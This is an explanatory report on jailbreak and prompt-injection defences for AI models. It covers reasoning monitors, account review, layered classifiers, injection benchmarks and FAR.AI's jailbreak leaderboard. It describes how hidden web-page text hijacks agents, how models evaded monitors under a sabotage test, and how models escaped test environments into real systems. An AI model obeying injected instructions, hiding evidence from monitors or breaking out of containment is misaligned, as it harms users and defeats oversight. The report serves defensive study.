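A more basic problem is that a model's written reasoning may not reveal what it is doing. OpenAI tested this by giving models arbitrary instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. For chains of thought of around 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to commit sabotage.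 The testers were deliberately trying to make the monitoring fail, and OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in its reasoning. But a user who can influence how a model writes its reasoning may also be able to keep evidence of misuse out of it, so reasoning monitors may become less useful against jailbreaks as models improve.

### Reviewing accounts

Some misuse is visible only across several conversations. An attacker might ask for a program in harmless-looking pieces over several days. OpenAI's automated systems look for such patterns, and accounts that exceed risk thresholds receive a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one.

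Repeated flags are much stronger evidence that a user is malicious than a single flag. Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and the service uses the classifier from the earlier example. When a user's first request is flagged, the chance that the user is malicious is only about 2 per cent. If the second request is also flagged, the chance rises to about 80 per cent, assuming the classifier's mistakes are independent.

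For some users, false flags clearly aren't independent. A consultant whom companies pay to break into their own networks will trigger a cybersecurity classifier repeatedly, and a calculation that assumes independence will rate the consultant as more and more likely to be a criminal. OpenAI admits that action against accounts is a coarse tool and that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

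Short of a ban, the company can watch an account more closely, block more of its requests, cut off its access to advanced biology or hacking abilities, or invite the user to apply for a programme for verified professionals. A business may serve thousands of people through a single account, so OpenAI lets businesses attach an identifier for each end user. OpenAI can then act against one person without shutting down the whole application. However, the identifier is optional, and a banned user can come back under a new account unless identity checks prevent it.

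OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter set of refusals, which it switches on for accounts it considers high risk. Under this setting, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests it would normally answer. The monitoring systems also take more context into account for these users. A researcher whom OpenAI has wrongly flagged can still use Astra for most other work, which is much better than being banned. But the stricter setting does not affect attackers whose accounts OpenAI has not yet flagged.

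### Repair after a report

When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer tries to reproduce it, changes the model or the classifiers, and runs the attack again. OpenAI describes a case in which its own automated search found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6. The company tested the jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of tasks involving software vulnerabilities. With blocking off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0 per cent of the tasks before OpenAI's changes and on none afterwards.

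That last result applies to one attack. The UK AI Security Institute also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, often within hours, and expected to find similar ones after OpenAI had dealt with those it reported. A good repair also stops attacks that resemble the reported one. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reran old cybersecurity jailbreaks and systematic variations of them, and none produced a working exploit on its benchmark. A search for new techniques did find jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI made further changes in response.

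### How much protection the layers add up to

Suppose a system has three layers and each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1 per cent of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If every layer misses the same attacks, 10 per cent get through, and the second and third layers add no protection.

Even a small overlap in the attacks that the layers miss greatly increases the share that succeed. If 2 per cent of attacks defeat all three layers through a shared weakness, and the remaining failures are independent, slightly more than 2 per cent of attacks get through. That is about twenty times the rate for fully independent layers. Nearly all of the successful attacks exploit the shared weakness, so a developer would gain more from fixing it than from improving any one layer against other attacks.

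Developers try to design safeguards so that an attack that defeats one is less likely to defeat the others. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and that pairing the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two text classifiers. *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends independent filters on prompts and answers, and monitoring the model's reasoning and activations. In its tests of known techniques in July 2026, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every universal jailbreak attempt, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

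OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 suggest that different safeguards still often miss the same cases. In cybersecurity, its monitoring caught 74.9 per cent of cases by checking the prompt and 79.8 per cent by checking the answer. If both figures cover the same cases and the two checks failed independently, together they should have caught about 95 per cent. The overall figure was 80.6 per cent, only 0.8 percentage points higher than checking the answer alone. Shared failures matter more when attackers can keep changing an attack until it gets past every layer, then reuse the version that works.

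## Hostile instructions in the material an agent reads

The classifiers and account reviews described so far are meant to detect users who want something prohibited. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker may not have an account with the developer.

### How an agent ends up obeying a web page

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page of bicycle pump reviews. The model requests the page, and the program around it fetches the text and adds it to the conversation. Near the bottom, in white letters on a white background, the page's owner has put an instruction for AI assistants to end their answer with a limerick about ducks. The user can't see this line, but the model receives it with the rest of the text. If the injection works, the model gives a fair summary of the reviews and adds the limerick at the end.

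Hostile instructions in a document can work because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where the user's message ends and a web page begins, but the model has only learned from training how to treat them, and nothing forces it to handle the text after a marker as data. The model also can't ignore every instruction it reads, because users want some of them followed. A programmer who asks an agent to install some software wants it to follow the installation guide, and a manager may ask an agent to deal with whatever a client's email requests. Whether the agent should follow an instruction in a document depends on what the user meant, which the model has to work out from the same sequence of tokens.

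An injection can also do harm, as in the earlier example of an email that makes an assistant send the user's other emails to an attacker. Anthropic notes that the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If it works one time in a thousand, the attacker can expect about one success per mailing. Anthropic also points out that agents that browse the web encounter more untrusted text, since any page, advertisement or embedded document could carry instructions.

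### Why safeguards against misuse do little here

Forwarding messages is ordinary work for an office agent, so a classifier that looks for malware or weapons recipes won't flag it. The action is wrong only because the user didn't ask for it, so a safeguard has to compare the action with the request. Banning the account doesn't help, because it belongs to the victim.

A safeguard against misuse can make injection easier. In one test of Fable 5.1 as a coding agent, the cybersecurity classifier sent about 64 per cent of requests to the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and every successful injection came through Opus 4.8.

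This comparison is somewhat unfair to Opus 4.8, because the classifier chose which requests Opus 4.8 received and the attacking program had trained against earlier Claude models. With a different set of fixed attacks, the success rate was about the same whichever model answered (0.06 and 0.07 per cent). Still, Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers interact badly and is working on the problem.

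### Training and detectors

OpenAI teaches its models the ranking of instructions described earlier and also trains them against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that writes injections while the model tries to finish its legitimate task. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of injections resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, making successful injections about 18 times rarer. These tests also used GPT-Red, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better.

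Astra also did well in a test that looked less like its training. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in which they could reach a simulated message board filled with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 per cent of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27 per cent of runs but never followed the instructions.

Training of this kind reduces a model's usefulness if it becomes so suspicious that it ignores the installation guide too.

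Detectors add a separate layer of defense. Anthropic's injection detectors check the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. A classifier also blocks tool calls that look dangerous in auto mode, now the default setting in its coding agent Claude Code, so an attack there has to get past both checks. Microsoft also uses detectors, along with a technique called spotlighting that sets untrusted text apart, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The drawback of detectors is false positives. A detector may flag an article about prompt injection because it quotes examples, which gets in the way of a user who only wants to read about the subject. A wrongly blocked action can also stall a long task that the user has left running.

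### Approval and limited access

An operator can require the user's approval before the agent does anything with serious consequences. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends this for payments, password use, data exports, changes to access and destructive operations. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask. When it tested the policy on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, the share of runs with an unintended outcome fell from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent for Astra.

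These tests were about accidents, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks. The policy is also only text in the prompt, and a model that is already following an attacker's instructions might not ask the user first. A payment program that won't run until the user clicks a button doesn't have this weakness. Both methods require the user to keep approving actions, and someone who has approved twenty harmless ones may approve the next without reading it.

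The principle of least privilege is to give an agent only the access its task requires. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf, so an operator can reduce the danger by removing either ability. An agent that can read the web but can't open the user's mailbox can't leak the messages in it. But it also can't do the sort of job people want agents for, such as finding an emailed invoice and paying it.

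TechRepublic also recommends checking every tool call against what the user is authorised to do. That would stop a hijacked agent from opening a colleague's private files, but an injected email could still make the agent forward the user's inbox, because users are normally allowed to forward their own messages.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Some researchers assume that a model may be misled by anything it reads, and try to limit the damage through the design of the system around it. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe one such design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Friday's agenda to whoever the project's web page lists as chair. One model receives this request but never sees the page, and writes a short program that fetches the page, extracts the chair's address, fetches the agenda and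 sends it. Another model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns the address. Hidden text on the page can't add a step such as forwarding the inbox, because the program was complete before the system opened the page.

The page could still supply a false address. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks this information against written rules before each tool call. A rule might prevent the agent from sending internal documents to an address found on a public web page unless the user approves. Microsoft's FIDES similarly labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is.

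On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantee, against 84 per cent for a system without the defence. The loss is modest, but someone also has to write the rules. The design also suits some work badly. If a manager asks an agent to do whatever a client's email requests, the agent can't plan the steps before reading the email. The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the truth of what it reports. CaMeL would not stop the limerick about ducks, or a sentence falsely praising one of the pumps, because either would be part of the summary.

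### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks were adaptive, because participants could revise an attack after it failed, but the rates include the failed attempts that preceded a working attack. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models.

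The security company Gray Swan has repeated these competitions through 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, also describes a three-week programme that rewarded people for hijacking agents running in real products, which comes closer to the conditions an attacker faces.

Gray Swan also built a benchmark from about 1,800 competition attacks that had worked on many models. The attacks are static, and the score is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario.

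| Model | Reported by | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Anthropic | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |

The two companies reported on slightly different sets of attacks. Gray Swan also tested the Claude models without their injection detectors but tested Astra with its safeguards on, so small differences between the companies' results mean little. For most other developers' models in Anthropic's comparison, the figure was between 24 and 53 per cent. Fable 5.1 was weakest when operating a computer through its screen, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent in coding. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2.

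These scores depend heavily on which attacks are in the set. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 scored 2.0 per cent when Anthropic released it. Its score rose to 4.8 per cent after Gray Swan updated the benchmark, although the later test also included replies from the fallback model. Contestants tailor their attacks to the models they are given, so those models usually do worse on the benchmark afterwards than newer ones. Anthropic therefore leaves those models out of its comparison, but the remaining scores are then for models that no contestant has specifically tried to break.

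### What a stronger attacker changes

Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trains it on those same scenarios against earlier Claude models and runs it unchanged on new ones, so it is closely tuned to the tasks but not to the model under test. In 2026 Gray Swan built a stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting.

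| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, detectors on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 resisted nearly every attempt by the weaker attacker but failed nine times in ten against the stronger one, though the model and scenarios were the same. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker was weak. The detectors helped most models a great deal but Sonnet 5 only a little. Even with the detectors on, the stronger attacker hijacked Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

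Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That is a fair point about an attack on one company, but it is less reassuring when an attacker sends one email to thousands of inboxes or studies a popular product that works the same way for everyone.

Results for agents that operate a computer through its screen have improved a lot. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers had a 78.6 per cent chance of hijacking Claude Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts in this setting, and 57.1 per cent with safeguards on. With the same number of attempts, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 14 scenarios. The February tests also found that Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment. Given the Opus 5 results, this may have been due more to a weak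 attacker than to the model's resilience.

In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in any of 110 scenarios with auto mode on, while 2.64 per cent of attempts succeeded without safeguards. Testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and each scenario allowed ten attempts. Despite this result, attacks could still succeed in almost 3 per cent of similar scenarios, and attacks designed to defeat auto mode might do better. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

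### Injection combined with ordinary software flaws

All these tests measure whether the model obeys the attacker. An agent also runs on ordinary software, which has its own flaws. In July 2025 a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could browse websites and use a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes their findings.

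The team discovered two software vulnerabilities but at first thought them useless because other protections in the product blocked their use. They then found they could bypass those protections by also hijacking the agent. The combined attack could have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged into. It worked about half the time, but OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts. The team adapted its approach as it went and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

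OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day, much faster than anyone can make a model immune to injection. This suggests that ordinary security work on the software around an agent is worthwhile even while the model is still vulnerable. Testing the model and the software separately is not enough, because a tester who looked only at the software might have dismissed both flaws as harmless.

### When the hijacked agent is a skilled hacker

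An intruder normally has to find a way into a company's network, but an agent that works for the company is already inside and has whatever passwords its user gave it. If the agent is only a competent office assistant, an attacker who hijacks it can misuse those passwords but may not get much further, and least privilege (giving the agent only the access its work requires) limits the damage. OpenAI's assessment is that Astra, given suitable tools and access, needs no step-by-step human direction to discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened systems and write exploits for them. An agent with those abilities might be able to break through the restrictions meant to contain it.

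Models have already done something similar without being hijacked. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. These incidents are evidence of what such agents can break into, but not of how easily an outsider could take control of one.

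Safeguards against misuse are more useful against injected instructions to hack than against instructions to forward an email, because hacking often looks harmful in itself. An injected instruction to break into a server may trigger Fable's cybersecurity classifier and switch the task to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was easier to hijack in the coding tests, but it is also less capable of hacking than Fable.

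Mythos lacks some of these safeguards, and its users may give it access to the networks an attacker wants to enter. Anthropic focused its injection tests on Fable because most people use that version. The underlying model resisted every attack in the coding requests it answered itself, but the cybersecurity classifier had let those requests through. An attacker who hijacks a Mythos agent would probably want it to do the kind of work that the classifier blocks.

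## Measuring resistance with automated tests

Like the injection results for Claude Opus 5, the results of automated jailbreak tests depend heavily on the attacker. The tester sends a model a large batch of harmful requests, usually disguised by an attack, and a program judges the answers. Testers calculate the attack success rate as the share of either attempts or requests for which the attack succeeds.

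The attack success rate can differ a lot depending on whether it is counted by attempt or by request. Suppose a tester tries ten attacks on each of 100 requests, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, across 40 of the requests. The rate is then 5 per cent by attempt and 40 per cent by request.

### What the score depends on

The failure rate depends on which requests are tested, even when nobody is attacking the model. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and 5.2 per cent of its answers in the sexual content category broke the rules. When the company replayed a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the figure was about 0.07 per cent. The difficult set is better for comparing models, and the ordinary sample for estimating how often users get such answers.

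Jailbreak testers must also decide how to treat dual-use requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index limited to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This avoids disputes over whether an answer was harmful but leaves out many of the hacking questions that developers find hardest to classify.

The tester then needs a rule for deciding which answers count as successful attacks. The same set of answers could get a high score under Wei and colleagues' rule, which counted any answer that was on topic, and a low one under Anthropic's, which required a certain amount of detail.

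Scores also rise with the number of attempts allowed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures single attempts, which succeed against GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4 per cent of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent for biological weapons. The company's injection scores in the earlier table allowed 15 attempts, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. An attacker may also get several turns within one conversation and use them to build up to a request gradually.

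Finally, testers can run a test with or without the safeguards around the model. OpenAI runs its published jailbreak test on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the product. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as GPT-5.5 on this test, but the new product may still be harder to misuse. OpenAI says Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models.

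Testing the model alone is still useful because it shows what an attacker gets after defeating the classifiers. It is also the realistic test for an open-weight model, because users can leave the classifiers out. Artificial Analysis therefore tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers.

### How the AI Security Leaderboard works

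The *AI Security Leaderboard*, from the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI, is the most detailed public comparison of hosted models. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 in June and July 2026. It used the companies' APIs, so the results reflect the safeguards around each model as well as its training.

FAR.AI collected 67 attack components from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of its own. Of these, 23 are ways of framing the harmful request, and 21 are additions such as a role for the model to play. Another 17 change the form of the text, for example by encoding it, and six are fixed follow-up messages. FAR.AI rewrote most of the published attacks because companies tend to block wording that has circulated widely.

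The components can form more than 100 million valid combinations. FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 from components that tend to work well. The random set shows roughly what an attacker without particular skill could find with this toolkit.

The tests used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, whatever reason the user gives. Two specialists reviewed each of these. The rest openly state a harmful aim. FAR.AI also sent every request ten times without an attack. Fable 5 answered none of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini answered one each, and Grok answered 15, so nearly all the later successes needed a jailbreak.

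Running every combination on every request would have taken more than two million prompts for the four models. FAR.AI cut this down with three stages, applied separately to each model and domain:

1. A combination had to succeed on at least four of eight requests.
2. If it did, it had to succeed on at least 12 of 24 new requests.
3. The survivors faced all 72 requests in the domain. FAR.AI counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of them, which is 54.

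The early stages reject few good jailbreaks. If the judge makes no mistakes and the requests are independent, a combination that works exactly 75 per cent of the time has about a 97 per cent chance of passing the first stage. The final threshold matters more, because it excludes a jailbreak that works on 70 per cent of requests, even though that jailbreak would be useful to an attacker.

### The judge's mistakes

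FAR.AI used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge the answers. The model scored how fully each answer complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how much of a checklist of harmful details it contained. An answer had to pass all three tests to count as a success. FAR.AI did not check whether the details were correct.

To check the judge's reliability, FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers themselves. The judge agreed with them on 89.0 per cent. It wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of true jailbreaks. In cyber, it missed 11.4 per cent of true jailbreaks and wrongly flagged none of the 92 failed attacks.

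These error rates may be somewhat too low. FAR.AI reviewed the answers on which the judge and the labeller had disagreed, which reduced the measured share of missed jailbreaks from 28.5 to 23.6 per cent. It did not recheck the answers on which they had agreed, so any mistakes they shared remain. The labellers were experts in red teaming, not in chemistry or biology.

The effect on a score depends on how often attacks really succeed. If the true rate is t, the judge reports on average

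measured rate = 0.764t + 0.023(1 − t)

because it catches 76.4 per cent of the successes and wrongly adds 2.3 per cent of the failures. For a weak system with a true rate of 50 per cent, the measured rate is about 39 per cent. For a strong one with a true rate of 1 per cent, it is about 3 per cent, and three quarters of the apparent successes are mistakes. A difference between 1 and 2 per cent on a leaderboard therefore means little unless someone has read the flagged answers.

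Missed jailbreaks affect FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks more than false alarms do. With these average error rates, a jailbreak has to work on about 98 per cent of requests for the judge to score it at 75 per cent. In cyber, it has to work on about 85 per cent. In biology, the judge missed a third of the true jailbreaks, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only 67 per cent on average and fall short of the 75 per cent needed.

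This calculation probably exaggerates the problem, since a judge is more likely to miss a vague answer than a detailed one, and the best jailbreaks may produce more detailed answers. The expert-built attacks did produce ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3, so the threshold is reachable. Random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four current models. The judge may be part of the reason, and filters are another likely reason. When the biology requests were sent without a jailbreak, the services for Grok 4.5 and Gemini blocked more than 80 per cent of them before the model could answer.

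### The results

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-built combinations | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

A combination appears here if it was universal in at least one domain. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked against Grok 4.5, compared with about 6 per cent of the random ones. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. The expert hadn't tailored them to any particular model, so someone who focused on Grok or Gemini could presumably do better.

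Judge error can't explain the gap between the two pairs of models. The judge's mistakes were fairly similar across models, and a few false alarms are very unlikely to lift a combination over the 75 per cent threshold.

In cyber, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol again yielded no universal jailbreaks, while random search found some for Grok 4.5 and Gemini. Grok 4.5 was no better in this domain than Grok 4.3. Anthropic's service blocked all plain cyber requests before the model answered, and OpenAI's blocked 81 per cent of the technical ones and 94 per cent of the openly malicious ones. The services for Grok and Gemini blocked none, leaving the model's own refusals as the main barrier.

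FAR.AI tested only written answers in a chat, without giving the models tools or letting them work through a long task. The cyber results therefore show whether a model will explain how to attack a system or write code for the attack, not whether a jailbroken agent could carry out an intrusion.

### What a jailbreak costs to find

FAR.AI published two cost estimates that are easy to confuse. The average in the table is what it spent testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For cyber alone, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24 for Grok 4.5. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to make sure it works reliably. Many of the jailbreaks may also be variations on one idea, which would make them look easier to find than they are.

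The other estimate, in an appendix to the *AI Security Leaderboard*, allows for this. It assumes an attacker who picks combinations at random, tries each on eight requests, and tests the promising ones on 103 requests in all. That number is large enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85 per cent of the time from one that works 75 per cent of the time. The expected cost is

cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × N/W × R

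Here c is the price of one attempt, and s is the average chance that a combination passes the short test. N is the number of combinations tested, and W is the expected number that would pass both tests. R corrects for similar jailbreaks, and equals 1 if the jailbreaks are all quite different and rises as they share more components.

Suppose each attempt costs 2 cents and one combination in ten passes the short test. The attacker then makes 17.5 attempts per combination on average. If 20 of 1,000 combinations would pass both tests, the attacker has to test about 50, which costs $17.50. If R is 2, the estimate doubles to $35.

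With FAR.AI's data, the estimated cost for cyber is $206 for Grok 4.5 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, W is practically zero, so the formula gives no finite cost. FAR.AI therefore sets W to about 3, because with a higher expected number of successes, the chance of seeing none would be below 5 per cent. This gives a minimum of $14,200 for both models in every domain, so it can't show which of them is harder to break.

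FAR.AI's headline claim is that the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold. In cyber, the appendix supports a more modest claim. The two stronger models cost at least $14,200 to break, about 69 times the estimate for Grok and 24 times the estimate for Gemini. The true gap may be much larger.

The dollar amounts are rough. They include the price of queries but not the attacker's time, building the toolkit, or new accounts to replace banned ones. When FAR.AI varied the length and strictness of the short test, the typical cost of jailbreaking Grok across the domains ranged from $120 to $925. The ranking of the models never changed, so it is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

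### What no successes in 1,000 attempts proves

Finding no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 in 1,000 random draws from FAR.AI's pool of combinations gives 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 0.3 per cent of the pool are universal jailbreaks. If the fraction were p, the chance of drawing none would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003.

With 100 million combinations, a limit of 0.3 per cent still allows for up to 300,000 working jailbreaks, though many would be near-copies of one another. The limit also covers only jailbreaks that FAR.AI's judge would have recognised.

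The 500 expert-built combinations aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a similar percentage. But they were chosen for their effectiveness, so it is reassuring that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted them.

Neither result covers attacks that use something outside the pool of 67 components, such as a newly invented way of framing requests. The universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found for GPT-5.6 show that the $14,200 minimum doesn't apply to skilled people using other methods.

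### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI also uses the attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires developers to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found attack of these types reliably produces usable help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. FAR.AI argues that any leading developer can meet the standard, because others have already described suitable defences and use them in their products.

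The standard is useful mainly for identifying failures. A developer whose model can be jailbroken with low-effort combinations of public techniques can hardly claim that the problem is unsolvable when two competitors have blocked them all. Passing means much less, as FAR.AI acknowledges, because a developer could train its safeguards on these components and still be vulnerable to others. FAR.AI therefore plans to update the list.

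A bigger gap is that FAR.AI's test contains no harmless requests, so a service that refused everything would get a perfect result. Fable 5's safeguards blocked all 360 harmful requests even without a jailbreak, but the test doesn't measure how many similar harmless ones they would block. Artificial Analysis combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, giving more weight to refusals. Adding a combined score like this to the standard would be sensible, although the weights are a matter of judgement.

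### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the models that FAR.AI tested. F5, which sells security products, runs its own automated index. F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) reports that Fable 5 entered the index at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which gives some support to FAR.AI's ranking. But F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts the newer Grok 4.7 High in third place. If FAR.AI's test gave a similar result, it would mean that the developer was able to fix the weakness in Grok 4.5 fairly quickly.

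Google's newer models still seem to be easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's. On Gray Swan's tracker, a single attempt against Gemini 4 Neon has a 5.7 per cent chance of success for chemical weapons, about four times the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 6.2 per cent chance for biological weapons, about twice Astra's rate. These figures don't cover hacking, where the gap could be different.

### Static and adaptive attacks

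All of FAR.AI's attacks are static, meaning that the tester fixes them in advance, including the follow-up messages. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because each requires a long search against the live system, which would be too expensive to repeat for thousands of combinations. It notes that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, where static attacks stop making progress.

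Static tests compare models fairly because every model faces the same attacks, and developers can rerun them after each change. But developers learn to block known attacks, and scores then improve faster than protection does. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.998 out of 1 on a set of known prompt injections. It scored 0.697 on stronger attacks in largely the same format, though these targeted web search and other tools.

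*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, shows how misleading the results of static tests can be. They used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

However, adaptive tests are harder to interpret because each model faces a different series of attacks. A poor result may be due to a weak model or a lucky search, and a good one may only mean that the attacker gave up too soon. OpenAI's jailbreak test uses attackers that adapt over a conversation and reports the model's worst-case performance. OpenAI warns that the results vary more as attackers get more attempts, and treats them only as a rough guide.

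### One message or a whole conversation

In most multi-turn tests, the attacker adapts to the model's replies, for instance by rewording a refused request or splitting it into smaller steps. Multi-turn attacks can also be non-adaptive, like FAR.AI's fixed follow-ups.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over several messages on 15 closed models. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection. They tested the models without the filters that a finished product would have.

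| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 was nearly as resistant as Claude Opus 4.5 to single-message attacks, but attacks in conversations succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Averaged over all models, the success rate of these conversational attacks ranged from about 20 per cent for gradual escalation to about 30 per cent for role play.

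The Amazon results are odd because the attack success rate was lower in conversations than with single messages. An attacker who may send several messages can always begin with the best single one and stop if it works, so extra turns shouldn't make success less likely. The fall must therefore come from differences between the two tests. They used different sets of attacks, and the conversation test counted each attack separately, with an average of almost five per conversation. If an attacker failed four times and then succeeded, the success rate for that conversation was only 20 per cent.

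For the same reason, some of the rise for the other models may not be due to the number of turns. Conley and Chang also calculated their margins of error as if all 6,986 attacks were independent, although they came from only 1,456 conversations, so the true margins are probably wider. Even so, gaps as large as Gemini's are good evidence that a single-message score is a poor guide to what an attacker can do over several messages. A better experiment would give the same attacker the same requests and allow one message in one condition and several in the other.

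### The model's operating conditions

The two Grok rows in the table come from the same model with reasoning turned off and on. Turning it on halved the attack success rate in conversations. FAR.AI also expects models to be harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer, and it ran all its final tests at high or near-maximum reasoning settings. Customers who choose a lower setting to save money may therefore be using a less resistant system than the one on the leaderboard.

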